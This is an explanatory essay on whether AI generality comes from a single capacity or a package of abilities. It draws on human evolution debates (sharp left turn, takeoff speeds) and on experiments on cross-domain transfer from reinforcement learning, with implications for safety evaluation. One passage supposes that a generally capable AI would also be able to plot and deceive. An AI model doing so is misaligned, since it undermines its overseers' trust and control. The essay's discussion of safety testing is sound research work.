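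A profile reports each ability separately, so it doesn't need weights to combine them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates each question's demands on 18 scales and uses the results to build ability profiles for 15 models. Such a profile can help predict where a model will fail, which a total score of 57 cannot do.

The list of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use may also leave out abilities that nearly all healthy adults have to the same degree, because psychologists drew it up by studying how people differ. A machine could lack one of those abilities and still get full marks. They also exclude physical skills because they want to measure only the mind, so a system could score 100 without being able to control a robot that makes a cup of tea.

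### What kind of generality is this?

Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, according to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025). They use a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance instead of one decisive test. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities, but hold that performance should settle the question. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, takes a similar position, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

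Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a high score doesn't show whether a model passed a test by reasoning or because the answers were in its training data. This is a serious problem for old benchmarks, but much less of one for open problems in mathematics and physics, since nobody had written down the solutions for a model to memorise. The model may still have relied on thousands of similar proofs, but mathematicians also rely on similar proofs.

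Critics also object that performance doesn't show how a system works, and so doesn't help researchers decide what to build next. That may be true, but it doesn't count against the claim that a system is general, since people judged one another to be intelligent long before anyone knew that brains contain neurons.

If general intelligence means learning and doing well at many kinds of task, the best AI systems have a good deal of it. A single system can write software, work on open problems in physics and complete freelance projects, a wider range of skilled work than almost any person could manage. Most of this work involves words, code and other symbols. Even within this range, an AI system's success is harder to predict than a person's, because it may easily solve problems that experts can't and yet fail on a simple diagram.

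The case for a general ability is weakest on learning. These systems learned an enormous amount in training, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which means that it did not retain later experience the way a new employee would. A person who starts a job knowing much less can become better at it than such a system after a few months of practice.

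## What does the human case tell us about how AI abilities will spread?

Training an AI system on mathematics may improve only its mathematics, or may also make it better at programming, chemistry or deception. Human evolution is the only known case of a mind gaining a very wide range of new abilities, so people who forecast AI often reason from it. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happened to our ancestors and about whether AI developers are repeating it.

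### The argument from evolution

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Natural selection still left them with brains that could later design Moon rockets. The argument from this to AI has four steps:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
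2. The difference gave people abilities in many fields that natural selection had never favoured.
3. A modest change to a mind can therefore add many abilities at once.
4. AI developers may come across a change of this kind, and their systems would then gain many abilities together, and suddenly.

Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting such a jump. Yudkowsky has also argued that a nearly finished AI could be much less powerful than the finished one. Chimpanzee brains share almost all of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

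The first step is true if "modest" can include a threefold increase in size. But two brains can be very similar even if an engineer who could build one would need a long time to work out how to build the other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix one of those in an afternoon, but somebody who has just built a first car that crawls might be two centuries away from building a rocket car.

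Grace objects to a related argument, that AI will advance quickly from the level of the least intelligent people to that of the most intelligent because human brains are so alike. The objection doesn't refute the first step, because a chimpanzee isn't a broken human, but it does suggest being cautious about the fourth. A small addition to an ape's brain could achieve so much because the rest of the brain was already there, and AI developers did not start with an ape's brain.

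The second step is hard to deny, since our ancestors didn't need rockets. The third is more doubtful, because our ancestors had brains close to the modern size more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Either something else happened in between, or the brain's effects took a very long time to show.

### Was the jump in minds or in culture?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture caused the jump in human abilities. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of ability across many fields.) Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Pope says other animals lose all that learning when they die. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast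 as genes do.

The calculation assumes that one adjustment to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Nobody knows how to check that, but the difference is so large that the conclusion could be right even if the assumption is far off.

Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste, because developers spend most of their computing power training one large model directly. A new method therefore has no billionfold loss of learning to recover, and he sees no reason to expect AI to suddenly become more general unless its training data also become broader. But he thinks AI could improve very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. The first has begun, as OpenAI's agents already complete some of the company's research tasks.

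The long delay before farming fits Pope's account well, but the account doesn't explain why culture grew rapidly only in humans. Chimpanzee communities have local tool traditions, so death does not wipe out everything they learn, but those traditions have hardly grown. Pope's account also needs some difference in the learners, such as language, better copying or more memory.

Better copying could have been enough to produce a jump in human abilities. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how long a skill survives as one learner copies another. If each learner copies it correctly 90% of the time, the chain breaks at the tenth learner on average. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. Steady progress in copying therefore brings faster and faster growth in what a group can keep. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that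 fails if it gets any step wrong. Raising its success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps it completes on average, which could look like a sudden gain in ability.

AI systems may also have a bottleneck that Pope's comparison misses. A model that works out how to repair a company's software usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for later training. Pope describes a similar loss in animals. If developers found a reliable way for all copies of a model to keep and share what they learn, abilities might improve quickly in many fields, for the same reason Pope gives for the human jump.

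### Was anything selecting for technology?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human jump was abrupt because natural selection had not been favouring the abilities involved. Ngo quotes him as saying that a chimpanzee's life depends little on designing technology or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would greatly improve those abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) concludes that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world. Ngo judges that even this gradual progress would be much faster than any mainstream forecast.

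Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills, which is the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument. He gives 40% to the idea that culture is of little use to a species until its general and social skills are good enough, and 15% to the idea that such skills are too complex for it to acquire. Either of the last two would make a jump likely even if something had been selecting for culture all along. Ngo calls the numbers very rough, and they mainly show how undecided the question is.

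Developers can also miss simple improvements. Ngo's example is neural networks, which AI researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. He adds that developers may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. It was trained only to predict text, so its other skills were by-products, much as rocketry was a by-product of human evolution. Later training on mathematics and programming fits Christiano's description better, because developers reward the skills they want.

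The record so far mostly favours Christiano. Imperfect AI systems came into wide use before better ones, and the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily. Individual abilities have improved much more abruptly, as research-level mathematics did between 2025 and 2026. But steady progress doesn't rule out a threshold that no system has reached yet.

### Many tools or one threshold?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one change could add so many abilities. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the key to intelligence is many tools, none of them fully general. He expects AI to progress as industry does, through "lots of little things" and a few bigger ones. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture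 came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear change in its architecture.

Hanson said two kinds of evidence could change his mind. The first was an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates, but researchers have found little sign of one beyond some extra wiring at the front of the brain. The second was a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. Language models come close to being an example, because one general recipe, in which a large network first learns to predict text and then practises tasks with feedback, has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and complete freelance projects. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

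A weaker version of Hanson's view is still plausible, because a trained network may contain thousands of narrow tools. But if training builds these tools, developers don't have to invent them one at a time, and many could arrive together. So he could be right that the mind is a collection of narrow tools, but wrong that AI progress will be spread out.

Ruthenis argues the opposite, that generality is all or nothing. In this view, a generally intelligent mind can take any new concept and immediately plan with it, while any other mind needs practice or a ready-made method. Ruthenis compares this to the difference between a universal computer and a device that falls just short of universality. An AI that crossed the threshold to generality would improve enormously, though perhaps not at once. And just as no AI could learn to drive red cars but not blue ones, it couldn't be a brilliant engineer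 without also being able to plot and deceive.

Ruthenis argues that language models have not crossed the threshold. If you tell one that "vulpnftj" is −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, though that word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis thinks the model already has a method for arithmetic with a blank space for the variable's name, and that everything language models do is a larger version of this. On that account, they have a great deal of crystallised knowledge but no fluid reasoning.

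AI systems have since solved some open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is a difficulty for that account. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that studies of existing systems tell us little about a truly general one. Ruthenis also thinks that a weak general intelligence would be very hard to recognise from the outside. Each claim might be true, but together they mean that almost no evidence could count against the existence of a threshold before an AI crosses it.

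### What the two views predict

The single-capacity and package views differ more on which AI abilities should improve together than on how suddenly they will improve. Neither view settles how sudden progress will be, because a single capacity can grow smoothly and a package can produce a leap when its last part is added.

| | Single-capacity view | Package view |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger network learns from the same material | It improves at most kinds of task | It improves mainly where the material is rich |
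| The same network gains a missing ingredient, such as lasting memory or skilled robot hands | Gains are modest unless the ingredient frees capacity | A whole group of abilities improves |
| What would count against the view | Large increases in size help with only a few kinds of task | Missing ingredients add little, or a system becomes dexterous from text alone |

AI companies usually change a model's size, data and training method at the same time, so researchers can't test these predictions cleanly by looking at new products. They would have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Even then, an ingredient such as lasting memory would be hard to classify, because it is also a kind of capacity.

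### Language models as a test of the package

Language models have the parts of the human package that people can write down, including language and a huge record of culture, but they have no hands and no childhood. Training does resemble childhood in one way, since a model can safely fail millions of times. The models' success at mathematics and physics is strong evidence that reasoning doesn't require a learner to have handled objects, which agrees with the studies of people born without hands.

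A defender of the package view can reply that people with hands produced the written record, so the models depend on human hands, as a child born without hands depends on other people's. That reply is less complete now that AI systems also add to the record, at least in mathematics, where finding a new proof requires no contact with the physical world.

The models' weaknesses in skilled movement and in learning on the job also fit the package view, but their trouble with pictures doesn't. The missing ingredients therefore don't explain every gap.

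None of this shows that language and culture are enough. Small language models can be trained on the same text as large ones and learn much less from it, and a library would be no use to a chimpanzee. As Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect, a learner also needs the capacity to absorb what is written. A better test of where knowledge comes from would start with large networks that had seen nothing written by people. Researchers could let them explore a simulated world and send one another messages, then see whether they built up a culture of their own and whether giving them hands made any difference.

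### Does training in one field help in another?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and will be better at avoiding traffic. A model that practises mathematics might learn something like Alice's routes or Beth's map. Researchers can find out which by testing it on other subjects.

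Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The main alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on the same mathematics problems and testing them on 12 benchmarks. The table gives seven of the results, as percentages.

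| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

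Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, while imitation lowered several. The same advantage for reinforcement learning appeared across more than 20 existing models.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the gain on each test by the starting score, averaging these proportional gains within a group of tests, and comparing the result with the average for mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the average proportional gain on other reasoning tests was about 80% as large as in mathematics, and on tests that need little reasoning it was 29% as large.

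Those figures depend heavily on two tests with very low starting scores. Without the planning test, the 80% would fall to about 15%, and without the conversation test, the 29% would fall to about 5%. A model that has only learned to predict text often fails to answer in the form a test requires, so some of the improvement may come from learning that form. Imitation raised the planning score just as much, which fits this explanation. The gains in science and programming are better evidence of transfer, but they are much smaller than the gain in mathematics.

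#### The same lessons, different results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that transfer also depends on the model. They trained the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but didn't help it on every other task. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer, but this doesn't explain why training made it worse at some tasks.

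The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose that before mathematics training, a model facing a new kind of puzzle would use algebra 20% of the time, search through the possibilities 30% and estimate 50%. The training rewards algebra and search equally, but never estimation. In an idealised version of the team's theory, estimation disappears and the other two keep their 2-to-3 ratio, so the model now uses algebra 40% of the time and search 60%. Its chance of choosing the right strategy doubles if only algebra solves the puzzle, but falls to zero if only estimation does.

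Cheng and colleagues tested whether strategies change this way by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared among the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the model used 5% of the time before training would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

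The researchers also let the models try each problem up to 1,024 times. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually made a model more likely to succeed on its first try but reduced the number of problems it could solve at least once. On a task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate on a single try from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. So reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while either widening or narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

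#### Which kinds of practice carry over

Some abilities improve with almost any kind of practice. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four kinds of training improved the model's mathematics, and training on the other subjects improved its science somewhat. Its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved unless it practised them directly. Mathematics may have improved with all four because the model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics, which any practice in reasoning could help it use.

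Other results conflict over whether mathematics practice improves programming. Huan's team had found that it did, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on either of two sets of mathematics problems made a model worse at programming, even though its average puzzle score rose from 9 to 24 with one set and to 21 with the other. The studies used different training problems and tests, and results that depend so heavily on those choices are a poor basis for a general rule.

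Broad practice seems to help more than narrow practice. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual task at a time and tested them on six. Training on a broad category helped with other categories, while training on a narrow one such as geometry helped less and could do harm. Training on games played over many turns carried over even less. For example, training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, lowered a model's score on the number game 2048. The researchers think a model can learn a default strategy that works in one game but is wrong for another.

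*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that AI agents' training carries over better to new settings when the training settings provide a lot of information and require complex planning. Reasoning step by step during training also helped agents in unfamiliar settings, even when it did not improve their scores in the setting they trained in.

These experiments show that transfer occurs but is uneven. They used fairly small models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, so they provide little evidence about how abilities spread during that initial training or in the largest systems. They also varied what a model was trained on but not its size, so they only weakly test the single-capacity view.

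### Forecasting from one field to another

A strong correlation between AI models' scores in two fields does not mean that training in one improves the other, since developers may have worked on both. Epoch AI's correlations between different kinds of benchmark help us guess how a new model will do on a test it hasn't taken, provided the developer trained it in roughly the usual way. To predict how extra training in mathematics will affect other abilities, we need experiments on transfer.

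If a company removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, the model's mathematics score will probably overestimate its knowledge of how to make a pathogen. If another company trains a model specially for biology, the model could have a dangerous ability despite a modest general score. In both cases, it is safest to test the dangerous ability directly.

Hanson recalls that in the 1960s people thought a machine that could play chess would be able to do anything. The opposite mistake, taking a low score in one field as strong reassurance about another, is at least as dangerous now. A model that can't reliably read a clock may still be excellent at finding flaws in software.

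Safety test results can also go out of date when a model gets extra training, even if that training looks harmless. In Huan's experiment, learning to imitate solutions to mathematics problems cut the model's score for following instructions from 69% to 42%. That test doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but models also learn to refuse through training, so further training could weaken that too. Testers should repeat the important tests after every round of training, and on the exact model that a company will release, since the same training can affect two models in opposite ways.

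They should also give the model many attempts. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 tries will usually fail a test that allows only one try. With 1,024 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is over 99%. One success may be enough for an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked, such as someone breaking into a computer. Later training could also turn a rare success into a reliable skill, as happened on a small scale with BoxNet.

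The deeper disagreement is over whether we can learn about much more capable systems by testing today's. Pope thinks we can, because researchers can already experiment with the ways AI might speed up its own progress, and he expects methods for keeping AI safe to carry over fairly well. Ruthenis thinks lessons from systems below the threshold will fail above it, and that developers may not notice when a system crosses it. Researchers could at least look for the broad gains that a threshold should eventually produce, by keeping a varied set of tests that no developer trains on and checking whether the scores all jump together after a single change to a model.
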